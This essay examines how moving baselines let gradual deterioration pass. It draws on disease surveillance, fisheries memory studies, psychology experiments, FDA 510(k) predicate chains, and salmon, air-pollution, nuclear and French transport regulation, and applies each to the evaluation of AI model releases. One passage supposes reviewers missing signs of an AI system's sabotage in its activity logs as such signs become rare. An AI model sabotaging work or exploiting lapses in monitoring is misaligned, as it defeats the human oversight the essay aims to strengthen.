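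Public-health agencies face a similar choice when they monitor disease. Suppose the number of patients who arrive at a hospital with a fever rises by 1 every day. Today's number is 4 above the mean of the previous seven days, however long the rise lasts. If the seven-day window ends two days earlier, so that the latest cases don't raise the baseline, the excess is always 6. If the baseline is the first day's number, the excess is 30 after a month and 365 after a year.

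The Early Aberration Reporting System, developed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses windows like these. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas. The C1 score is today's count minus the mean of the previous seven days' counts, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary). C2 is the same but with the two-day gap. Either score triggers an alarm when it exceeds 3.

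A perfectly steady rise never sets off either alarm once it fills the window. If the count rises by 1 a day, the standard deviation of any seven consecutive days is 2.16, so C1 is 4/2.16, or 1.85, and C2 is 6/2.16, or 2.78. A steeper rise gives the same scores, because it increases the excess and the standard deviation by the same factor. A sudden start may set off an alarm in the first few days, but if nobody acts on it, the alarm stops while the count keeps rising.

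A third score, C3, adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on the last three days and raises an alarm when the total is above 2. The steady rise scores 5.3, so C3 detects it. But real counts also vary at random, which increases the standard deviation, so C2 may stay below 1 on most days of a slow rise.

Short windows suit the sudden outbreaks these methods were meant to detect. They need little past data and compare today with days in the same season. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* also describes a method with a longer window, which US officials have used since 1989. It compares recent cases with those at the same time of year in the previous five years. If cases rise by 10 a year, however, the current figure is always 30 above the five-year mean. Averaging over more years makes this gap larger, but it stays constant.

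A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, can detect a slow rise because it remembers earlier excesses. Each day, the user adds the difference between the count *x* and a fixed expected level *μ*, minus a small allowance *k* for random variation, and resets any negative total to zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Suppose the hospital expects 20 patients a day, allows 2 for random variation, and sets the alarm at 15. If the average count rises by 0.1 a day, it is never more than 0.4 above the previous week's mean, but the cusum reaches the alarm level on day 37, when the average count is 23.7. If the hospital instead used yesterday's count as the expected level, the daily excess would be 0.1, which is less than the allowance of 2, so the cusum would stay at zero. A daily allowance combined with a moving baseline has the same effect as a non-inferiority margin that resets with each approval.

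The expected level can be hard to choose. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* points out that disease patterns may be unstable and that a change in reporting methods can look like a change in disease. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* describes a hospital monitoring system in New South Wales that based the expected level on recent counts. The paper reports that the system's cusum-based index kept rising for as long as cases did, which kept it visible to staff. But the system missed outbreaks of diarrhoea and whooping cough, and the paper warns against relying on too short a baseline when such a system is new.

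### Where the guarantees stop

These methods need a measurable outcome, which can be difficult to get even in medicine. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for detecting cancer early, where the result may change what patients and doctors do, so it may never become clear whether the result was correct. For AI-assisted attacks, the outcome of interest is even rarer, and testers have to use substitutes such as success on a laboratory task. An approval rule can keep results on the substitute from getting worse without controlling the risk of real attacks.

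The population also has to stay reasonably stable. When Feng and colleagues let the relative quality of different versions change over time, the count rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, and looks for rules that would work when the distribution changes. AI developers should expect this difficulty, because attackers change their methods and users find new purposes for a model.

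Finally, someone must still be able to run the old version. Comparing versions is easier with software than with drugs, because a manufacturer can run the original and the update on the same patients' data today instead of relying on an old placebo trial. An AI developer that keeps its old models can do the same. An outside tester who can reach a model only through the developer's service can no longer make the comparison once the developer withdraws that model.

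## Studies of how people lose track of gradual change

When nobody can run an old model any more, people have to judge a new one partly from memory. Ecologists and psychologists have studied how changing conditions affect people's sense of what is normal. In field studies, people with less experience fairly consistently know less about past losses. The laboratory evidence is more limited, and a co-author of a well-known paper no longer stands by it.

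### What older fishers know

Pauly's 1995 paper on shifting-baseline syndrome included no data to test the idea. According to *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, he had noticed the pattern among fisheries scientists, not fishers.

Other researchers looked for the same pattern among fishers. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed three generations in the Gulf of California and found that older fishers named more species as depleted than younger ones did. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of older beach-net fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, recognised that people had overfished one species of shark, while beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there.

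Generations can disagree even if everyone's memory is perfect. If catches fall by 3% a year, a fisher with ten years' experience has seen a 26% drop, and one with forty years' experience has seen a 70% drop. The younger fisher is mistaken only if she assumes the catch in her first year was the natural level. If the older fisher believes catches have fallen by only 20%, she has forgotten part of the decline.

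Papworth and colleagues (2009) called the younger fisher's mistake generational amnesia and the older one's personal amnesia. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes personal amnesia as a mismatch between the change a person perceives and the actual change. To demonstrate either kind, researchers need independent evidence that the environment changed. Otherwise, older people's belief that everything used to be better would count as proof.

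McClenachan (2009) used old photographs of people posing with their catch in Key West, Florida, a record that doesn't depend on memory. The trophy fish became much smaller over the decades, but customers kept paying for the trips. The photographs are strong evidence that the fish changed, but weaker evidence about what the customers considered normal, since nobody asked them.

People sometimes notice slow change. On Sainte-Marie, an island off Madagascar, 93% of the men and all the women interviewed for *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?* said that fish had become scarcer. In *Telling the same story*, a study of a Brazilian fishing village, the fishers' accounts and the landing records both showed cheaper species replacing large, valuable fish. These results are stronger evidence against personal amnesia than against generational amnesia, because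 people can notice a decline during their own lives without knowing how much was lost before they were born.

### How common the pattern is

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries. The studies contained 77 measures of how people of different ages or levels of experience saw their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures, which is 71% of the total and 86% of those with clear results. Younger people had the higher baseline in 9, and 13 were unclear. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 clear results) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

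This is good evidence that the difference between generations is common, but little evidence of how large it is. The studies varied too much to combine, so Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result and gave small studies the same weight as large ones. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worse water was over 70% lower among younger generations than older ones. Other studies found almost no difference. The average study scored 2 out of 5 for quality, and some researchers who found no effect of age may never have published their results.

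All 73 studies also questioned people of different ages at one point in time instead of following a population over the years, so a gap between age groups could have another explanation. If young people in every decade pay less attention to fish than older people do, surveys will show a gap even when the population's baseline never changes.

For AI, the most important limitation is that about four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work, and few came from the scientists and officials who set targets. Soga and Gaston worry that managers with low baselines will set unambitious targets, but they also cite a 2021 study of UK nature reserve managers as possible counterevidence.

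### A short baseline despite long records

Written records can correct a bad memory only if people use them. Historical records show that the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century. But in 2012, the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration goals for the bank using data from the previous ten years. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* points out that this ignored two centuries of loss and that the committee did not consider restoring the fish communities.

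This could have happened without anyone forgetting anything. Recent data are often more complete and easier to compare, so a careful official could reasonably use them as the baseline. An AI developer with hundreds of pages on its last three models and ten pages on its first would have the same reason to leave the first one out.

Soga and Gaston favour giving people accurate historical information where nobody can restore the environment quickly, but they note that such information often has limited and short-lived effects.

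### What people treat as normal weather

People can also adjust within a few years. Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how often Americans mentioned the weather on social media. People posted a lot about unusual temperatures at first, but less as the same temperatures returned in later years. The researchers estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on only the last several years.

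With a baseline this short, steady warming never looks large, just as hospital cases that rise steadily never get further above their recent average.

Moore and colleagues also found that unusual temperatures still made people's posts more negative after people had stopped remarking on the weather. People had got used to the temperatures but still minded them. So if users of an AI system complain less about a fault each year, its developer should not assume that the fault does less harm. Posts are an imperfect measure of what people have got used to, though, because someone may stop mentioning the heat and still know that it is unusual.

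The way data are presented also affects how much change people perceive. In experiments published by Liu, Snell and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, some people saw a curve of winter temperatures and others saw whether a lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the yes-or-no data thought the climate had changed more, although both charts represented the same warming. The temperature curve rises gradually with a lot of variation, whereas a lake that used to freeze and now rarely does seems to mark a sudden break.

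A chart that makes a change look larger is not necessarily more accurate. Yes-or-no data show a gradual change clearly only if the change crosses the dividing line. If winters warm from −10°C to −7°C, the lake still freezes every year and the yes-or-no chart shows no change. A chart of whether AI models can complete a particular cyberattack would stay at "no" while they progressed from completing a tenth of the steps to nine-tenths.

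### A study of gradual misconduct that failed to replicate

The experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) put people in a position much like a release reviewer's. It would be the most relevant experiment on gradual change if its results were reliable.

In the first of four studies, 76 people, mostly students, looked at pictures of jars of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of how much money was inside. By approving an estimate, they declared that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Every jar held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for the group that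 had seen the sudden jump.

The gradual series resembles the ten AI releases that each pass a check against the one before. Each estimate was within 10% of the previous one, but by the fourth round the estimate was more than 10% above the amount in the jar.

Reviewers also had a small financial reason to approve. They received 4% of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty if it was wrong. Even someone who knew the estimate was false could expect to gain about 6 cents by approving it. In the fourth study, Gino and Bazerman instead paid 65 people for judging accurately. Approval fell to 19% when the estimates had risen gradually and to 3% when they had risen suddenly.

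These figures now deserve little weight. Bazerman wrote in 2025 that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the results of a representative study from the paper, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

Gino's other work has also come under suspicion. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation into data fabrication, and journals have retracted four of her other papers. *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe Leif Uri, 2026), a November post by the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada, challenged the data in a fifth, from 2011. Gino denies the allegations. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her legal claims. The 2009 paper is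 not among these five, so its failed replication is the better reason to set its results aside.

Other researchers have studied how people's dishonesty grows. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites work by Welsh and colleagues suggesting that gradual change makes it easier for people to excuse their own conduct. For example, the researchers Snyder and Christian say in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* that someone who thinks "No one got hurt" may do something slightly worse the next time. The same could happen to a developer that judges its own releases, but this work does not show that an outside reviewer would miss a gradual decline.

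### Standards that move with the cases

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed that people's standards can shift when the mix of cases changes. In the first experiment, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not change how they judged the dots.

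The researchers ran seven experiments, all with Harvard students.

| What people judged | Participants | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | People called more ambiguous dots blue |
| Dots | 39 | The same, after telling people to expect it | The same |
| Dots | 91 | The same, after asking some people to stay consistent and offering some of them a bonus | The same |
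| Dots | 37 | The same, gradually for some people and suddenly for others | The same, whether the change was gradual or sudden |
| Dots | 22 | Blue dots became more common | People called fewer ambiguous dots blue |
| Faces | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | People saw more ambiguous faces as threatening |
| Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals became rarer | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

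The last experiment most resembles a release decision. Students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. Online raters had already scored every proposal, so Levari and colleagues could tell whether the students' standards had changed. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students grew stricter about the ambiguous ones.

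Relative judgement can therefore make standards stricter as well as looser. Suppose a reviewer always flags the most harmful fifth of a model's answers. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in harmfulness, she flags everything above 8. If a later model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 20, her cut-off rises to 16, and she passes an answer with a harmfulness of 10 that she would have flagged before. If a safer model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 5, her cut-off falls to 4. She flags 20% of the answers each time, so a count of flagged answers would not show either the deterioration or the improvement.

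The evidence that standards loosen as the target becomes more common is much weaker. Only one of the seven experiments made the target more common, and it used coloured dots and 22 students. Levari and colleagues did not test whether people become more lenient about ethics when they see more unethical proposals. The result for dots makes such leniency plausible, but people may hold firmer views about right and wrong than about the boundary between blue and purple.

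A sudden change in the mix had about the same effect as a gradual one. If this applies to AI, developers could not solve the problem by making fewer, larger releases, because reviewers would still adjust to whatever they had seen most recently. The shift was smaller, but did not disappear, when students could win $10 for being among the five most consistent. Asking them to be consistent without offering a reward did not reduce the shift.

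Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching a picture for a target usually miss more targets when targets are rare. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas the students judging dots became more willing. Someone who searches thousands of lines of an AI system's activity for signs of sabotage may therefore become less alert as they become rarer, while someone who rates single answers may become stricter.

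### A wider meaning of "safety"

The word "safety" may be an example of a shifting standard in AI. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a common engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people now also use the word for AI's effects on social injustice, for threats to human existence, and for milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing.

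This resembles what Levari and colleagues found, but the cause is probably different. The students' standards widened because bad cases became rare, whereas Fearnley and Habli mainly attribute the wider meaning of "safety" to new technology that causes new kinds of harm and makes old ones worse. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and takes no position on whether the change is an improvement overall.

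Whatever the cause, a wider definition makes it harder to compare models over time. A developer might give its first model a safety score of 90, based only on physical harm. A later model scores 82 on physical harm and 98 on each of three milder harms that the developer has since added. Its average is 94, so it looks safer than the first model even though its physical harm score is 8 points lower. If models do badly in the new categories, a later model can also look less safe even though its physical harm score has risen.

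Even the older definition partly depends on a moving baseline. Fearnley and Habli note that engineers have no universal standard for acceptable risk and that judgements of it draw on existing good practice, which can change.

### What carries over to AI releases

None of these studies tested people who evaluate AI systems. How well the findings apply to them probably depends on their job.

Labelling AI answers as harmful or harmless is the work most like the students' task in the dot experiments. Labellers make hundreds of quick judgements, and the mix of answers changes as developers improve their models. A committee that meets every few months to approve a release sees far fewer cases, and has written reports and time to discuss them. An effect that appears over hundreds of judgements in one sitting may not last until the committee's next meeting.

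Generational amnesia is a more likely problem for such a committee, and it could develop much faster than in a fishing village. If a quarter of a company's safety staff leave each year, 42% of the original staff remain after three years. If the staff has also doubled in size every year, those who remain make up only 5% of it. The other 95% joined after the first model and may know about it only from documents.

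Numerical limits give some protection against shifting baselines, because a model's score does not depend on what anyone remembers. But people still set the limits, decide when to revise a policy, and interpret words such as OpenAI's "meaningful" or Anthropic's "significantly". A new employee who has only known highly capable models might interpret "significantly" differently from a colleague who remembers GPT-2, even if both read the same sentence carefully.

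A developer could test its graders by mixing 200 answers they graded three years ago into today's work without telling them. If they flagged 80 of these answers then and flag only 60 now, their standard has probably loosened. The developer would still need to ask the graders for their reasons, since they may have learned since then that some of the answers were harmless.

Testing a committee would take more effort. Researchers could give two groups of experienced reviewers the same file on a new model. One group would already have approved a series of slightly less capable models, while the other would have seen only the first model in the series. If the first group approved the new model more often, that would be direct evidence that gradual increases in capability make reviewers more lenient. Gino and Bazerman made essentially the same comparison with jars of pennies.

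## How regulators have handled approvals that build on one another

Regulators of medical devices, rivers, air quality and nuclear power have spent decades approving long series of changes, each starting from what they approved before. Their records include cases in which a baseline moved and regulators, courts or legislators tried to correct it. These records are not experiments, because nobody can rerun the same decisions under a different rule.

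### Medical devices that descend from other devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to convince the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, but generally does not have to prove that the device is safe and effective. Once the FDA clears the new device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate, so the baseline can move with every clearance.

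*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee's review requested by the FDA, found that nobody had systematically assessed whether each of the first predicates was safe and effective. These were devices already on sale when Congress created the process in 1976. In 1990, according to the review, Congress formally allowed manufacturers to use later devices as predicates. Each device in a chain going back to 1976 could therefore match its predicate perfectly even if nobody had tested the first one. The simulated series of drug trials, by contrast, began with a placebo-controlled trial.

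The committee also found that new technology rarely kept the FDA from accepting a device as equivalent to its predicate. About 15% of the moderate- and high-risk devices the agency ruled on between 2005 and 2007 had new technological features, and it found about 99.5% of these substantially equivalent to their predicates. This doesn't prove that reviewers were lax, since manufacturers may not submit devices that they expect to fail.

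The committee concluded that the FDA could not make 510(k) a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as manufacturers only had to show equivalence to a previously cleared device. It recommended that Congress replace the process. It did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it thought that years of use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older ones. But it found the data on harm after sale too poor to support a firm conclusion either way. This is good evidence that a chain of comparisons can leave a regulator not knowing how safe the products it clears are, though not that the products got worse.

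All 13 members of the Institute of Medicine (IOM) committee agreed on the criticism of the FDA's 510(k) process, which led to a sharp exchange with manufacturers, according to *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report* in Cardiovascular Business. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* (Pilot, 2011) defended the process and argued that burdensome regulation was already driving research to Europe and elsewhere. The FDA said it was open to improving 510(k) but did not want to abolish it, and the process survived.

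### From one AI device to the next

Almost all medical AI in the United States has come through this process. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate with no AI in it. The task also changed often along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered these changes a safety concern.

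A change of task is a different problem from the gradual loss of quality in the statistical models. Suppose a program that measures lung nodules on a scan becomes the predicate for one that finds nodules, which becomes the predicate for one that decides which patients a doctor should see first. Each program might do its job well and resemble the one before it. But the third performs a task that nobody considered when the FDA cleared the first.

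Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. That is mildly reassuring, though a recall happens only after someone notices a fault. The Institute of Medicine's committee had already warned that recalls are a poor measure of safety.

Newer data suggest that the chains are growing quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA cleared 159 of them through 510(k), and manufacturers relied on 141 different main predicates. Of these predicates, 137 had also come through 510(k), and 91 used AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. If every generation took that long, a chain would pass through nine generations in 20 years.

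An outsider would struggle to measure the total change along such a chain, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity. If each device's summary had the same independent chance of including both, only about 2.5% of three-device chains would have both figures for every device. Clinical trials could supply the missing evidence, but *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials for just six of 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023.

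Clearance also does not establish that two current devices agree with each other, because they may have been cleared by comparison with different predicates. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that assess plaque in the heart's arteries, makes this point and adds that clearance does not certify a clinical benefit.

A manufacturer can make minor changes to its cleared software without a new FDA clearance. In guidance from 2017, however, the FDA tells manufacturers to compare each changed version with the version it most recently cleared and to consider all the changes since then together. If, hypothetically, a 5-point change in accuracy required a new clearance, three successive increases of 2 points would add up to 6, and the manufacturer would have to submit the third update. If it compared each update only with the previous one, it would not have to submit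 any of the three.

This baseline stays fixed between clearances and moves at each one, much like Anthropic's February rule for models released between Risk Reports. It guarantees that small changes eventually get a review, but not that the reviewer will look back past the last clearance. Among 69 AI tools for detecting or diagnosing disease, *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified eight that manufacturers had improved after launch and resubmitted to the FDA.

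Congress closed a related gap in December 2022, when it wrote into law the plans that let manufacturers make agreed updates without returning to the FDA. A new device whose predicate has such a plan must be compared with the version of the predicate that the FDA cleared, before any planned updates. Without this rule, the baseline for a new product could have been a version that no reviewer had seen. The rule still affects few devices, since Almarie and colleagues found plans in only 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024.

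### Salmon, dams and the damage already done

Under the US Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. Before acting, an agency consults a specialist agency, which for salmon is the National Marine Fisheries Service. The specialists write a "biological opinion", in which they consider the action's effects on top of an environmental baseline. That baseline includes the past and present effects of human activity in the area.

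Young salmon in the Columbia and Snake rivers have to pass a series of federal dams on their way to the sea, and many die. In 2000, the Fisheries Service found that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight species of salmon and steelhead trout. In 2004, it found that a ten-year plan would not jeopardise any of the thirteen listed species in the area. It reached the second finding by changing the comparison, without pointing to any improvement in the condition of the fish or in the effects of the dams.

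The Fisheries Service compared the plan with a "reference operation", a hypothetical schedule for running the existing dams in the way that would most help the fish. It also decided that the agencies had no choice about some operations for irrigation, flood control and power, and left these out of the action under review. It would consider the overall condition of the species only if the rest of the plan was appreciably worse for the fish than the reference operation.

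Suppose a population can sustain itself only if 60% of its young fish survive the journey. With the dams run in the best possible way, 62% would survive, and under the proposed plan 58% would. A reviewer who looks only at the difference may call a loss of 4 percentage points too small to matter, but comparing the plan's 58% with the required 60% shows that the population will decline.

In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the agency's 2004 analysis. The judges reasoned that its method would let agencies gradually destroy a species as long as each step was modest, and that Congress had meant to prevent such a "slow slide into oblivion". They said the analysis manipulated the variables so that "the dead fish were really alive".

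The Fisheries Service objected that counting all the damage already done would in effect make the agencies proposing an action answer for harm that others had caused, and might leave them unable to do anything at all once a species was in danger. The court answered that an action jeopardises a species only if it causes some new harm. An agency may act if it leaves the species no worse off, but it may not push a species from a precarious state into likely extinction or deepen the danger for one already in jeopardy.

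The baseline determines how much a new harm matters, but it doesn't make the agency responsible for earlier harm. Killing another 1,000 fish might be lawful if the population is large but unlawful if the population is close to collapse.

The court also ruled that the baseline included the dams' existence, because they had already been built, but not their operation, because the agencies could still change it. The same distinction applies between AI models that anyone can download and those a developer still hosts, since the developer can still change how the hosted models run.

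The judges ruled on the method of analysis and did not decide whether the plan would doom the fish. The case, which began in 2001, continued after their ruling. In 2016, Judge Michael Simon found yet another biological opinion for the dams unlawful (*National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*).

Later disputes have concerned how to define the boundaries of an action. In 2010, the same appeals court considered a hatchery that the government had built to make up for the effects of a dam, but which now threatened another species. The court, in an opinion by Judge Berzon, faulted the wildlife agency for analysing only five years of an operation that would continue indefinitely. Dividing a long operation into short ones would give an agency the same advantage that a developer gains by dividing a large release into small ones.

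In 2019, the federal wildlife agencies defined the baseline in their regulations to include the effects of existing facilities and continuing activities that an agency has no discretion to change. They revised the wording in 2024. The definition follows the court's distinction, but it leaves agencies with a reason to claim that they have little discretion. The Ninth Circuit noted that under the rejected method, putting an activity in the baseline could mean that nobody considered its effects.

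### A pollution allowance that projects use up

The Clean Air Act has a programme for places where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Without it, companies could keep adding pollution until the air only just met those standards. The U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* requires states to ensure that pollution does not rise above its baseline by more than a fixed amount, called the increment, and that it also stays below an absolute ceiling.

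*Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers*, a 2010 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, set increments for fine particles, which limit how much their concentration may rise. In most areas that meet the standards, the annual average may rise by up to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. Every project draws on the same increment, so if four factories apply to build in such an area and each would affect the air in the same place, their combined effect there must stay within that limit.

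| Factory | Adds (micrograms per cubic metre) | Total rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | Passes |
| Second | 1.5 | 3.0 | Passes |
| Third | 0.8 | 3.8 | Passes |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 4.1 | Fails |

The fourth factory adds the least emissions but is the only one to fail. Its owner could reasonably complain that earlier applicants used up the allowance, but can see in advance how much is left and can build if someone first cuts emissions elsewhere. If regulators had checked each factory separately, all four would have passed, and similar factories would have kept passing however high total emissions rose.

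The choice of baseline date has been more troublesome. The EPA once tried to set a single date for the whole country but did not succeed. The date now depends on the area and the pollutant, and the clock generally starts when the first large plant applies for a permit. Growth in traffic and small businesses before then becomes part of the baseline. If their pollution raises the average from 6 to 7 micrograms before the first application, the increment allows a rise to 11 instead of 10. After the date, their emissions use up the increment too. (New construction at large plants counts from an earlier, fixed date.)

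Regulators also mostly have to calculate how much pollution has been added since the baseline date, because air monitors measure only the total. They do this by modeling the effects of changes in emissions. An error in the estimated baseline then affects the allowance for every later project. If a state learns that pollution has exceeded an increment, it has 60 days to review its plan for the area, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The review covers the whole plan, not just the last project.

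The EPA's 2010 rule also let a project skip the full analysis of combined pollution if its own contribution fell below a "significant impact level". For fine particles, the annual level in most areas was 0.3 micrograms. Fourteen projects that each added 0.29 micrograms would have been exempt, yet together they would have added 4.06, more than the whole increment. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the exemption in court. The EPA conceded that its rule gave officials too little room to demand a full analysis when an increment was nearly used up, and a federal appeals court struck down the exemption in 2013.

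The programme does use a moving baseline for one purpose. When a company alters an existing plant, officials decide whether the change needs a full review partly by comparing the plant's expected emissions with its recent actual emissions, under a test in the eCFR. A plant could therefore grow in small steps without triggering this review, but every extra tonne emitted after the baseline date still counts against the area's increment. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly apply the baselines in the opposite order, fixed first and moving second.

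### Accident limits that depend on the total

The owner of a nuclear power plant may ask to change its licence many times, for instance to test a pump less often. Each change can make an accident slightly more likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance on such requests in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), known as Guide 1.174, and revised it in 2018.

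The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly measures a reactor's risk by its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the core. The commission limits how much each change can raise this frequency, and the limit depends on the reactor's total core damage frequency.

| Rise caused by the change (per reactor per year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
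| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The second measure, large early release frequency, covers accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before emergency workers can protect people nearby. Its limits are ten times stricter, and a change has to satisfy both sets of limits.

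Suppose a reactor's core damage frequency is 65 in a million, and its owner proposes five successive changes that would each add 8 in a million. The first four would bring the total to 97 in a million. The fifth would bring it to 105, above the limit of 100, so the NRC would normally refuse to consider it even though it is no bigger than the other four. The NRC measures each increase from the plant's current state, so the baseline moves as changes are made, but the limit on the total is fixed.

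Very small changes could still add up, because an owner doesn't have to calculate the total frequency for them. A hundred changes that each added 0.9 in a million would raise the frequency by 90 in a million. To guard against this, the NRC wants owners to look for ways to reduce risk instead of adding to it if there are signs that the total frequency is considerably above 1 in 10,000. It also expects owners to track the combined effect of their changes. The plant's risk model should already include earlier changes, and the owner should list the calculated effect of any that it leaves out. The NRC says this tracking helps show that an owner is not using risk assessment just to "systematically increase risk".

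Owners can also combine several changes in one request, so that a safety improvement makes up for a loss elsewhere. The NRC accepts this but asks for the effect of each change as well as the total. An owner may not offset a higher risk from fairly likely accidents, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Under any rule based on a total, several small improvements can hide a serious new danger.

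The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed any increase in risk that still left the public adequately protected. It chose to permit only small increases because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. It also treats its numbers as approximate and describes the lines between the categories as "intentionally blurry", which leaves room for judgement near each limit. Owners can use another method if they can justify the result.

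Guide 1.174's limit on total core-damage frequency applies to each reactor separately, and the guide does not cap the number of reactors. A hundred reactors at the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would together have a core-damage accident about once a century, and two hundred would have one about every fifty years. A similar limit for each AI model would not cap the combined risk from all models.

### At least as safe as before

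French law requires a new or modified tram, metro or similar system to be, overall, at least as safe as the existing one or as comparable systems elsewhere. French engineers call this principle GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"), and a European railway standard describes a version of it. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), by STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply it.

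Under GAME, the baseline can move only toward lower risk. Suppose the first tram system has a risk of 100 and better brakes reduce the risk of the second to 90. The third may then not exceed 90. If the rule instead allowed a 5% increase each time, the next three systems could have risks of 94.5, 99.2 and 104.2, so the last would be riskier than the first. Because GAME allows no increase, each gain is kept even if designers make systems safer only occasionally.

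The 510(k) process nominally has the same standard, since the FDA clears a device after finding it as safe and effective as its predicate. But the two processes differ in how much evidence the comparison requires and what can serve as the reference. A US manufacturer can choose an old predicate that nobody has tested. In France, the reference system must have run for at least two years with a good safety record, and STRMTG prefers one that opened recently. The applicant must also identify every way in which the reference falls short of current technical standards and either correct or justify each shortfall.

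These conditions also have limits. If a tram system has a serious accident once in 50 years on average, it has a 96% chance of getting through two years without one. A clean two-year record therefore can't distinguish it from a system that is twice as safe. Measurement error also allows small increases in risk to go unnoticed and add up. If each new system is 1% more dangerous than the last and nobody can detect the difference, ten systems in a row could pass as equivalent while the risk rose by about 10%.

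STRMTG does not think numbers alone can prove that a whole transport system is safe, because too many factors interact. Much of the comparison depends on engineers' judgement of whether each hazard has an adequate safeguard. If no comparable system exists, which is common for real innovations, the applicant has to analyse the risks directly.

The principle can also rule out changes that would save lives. Suppose a new tram line would cause one more death a year than existing lines but prevent three deaths by taking people out of cars. A regulator that cared only about the total number of deaths would accept the line. STRMTG, however, excludes deaths prevented on the roads from the comparison, because counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Designers also can't make up for a greater risk of collisions or derailments by protecting pedestrians better.

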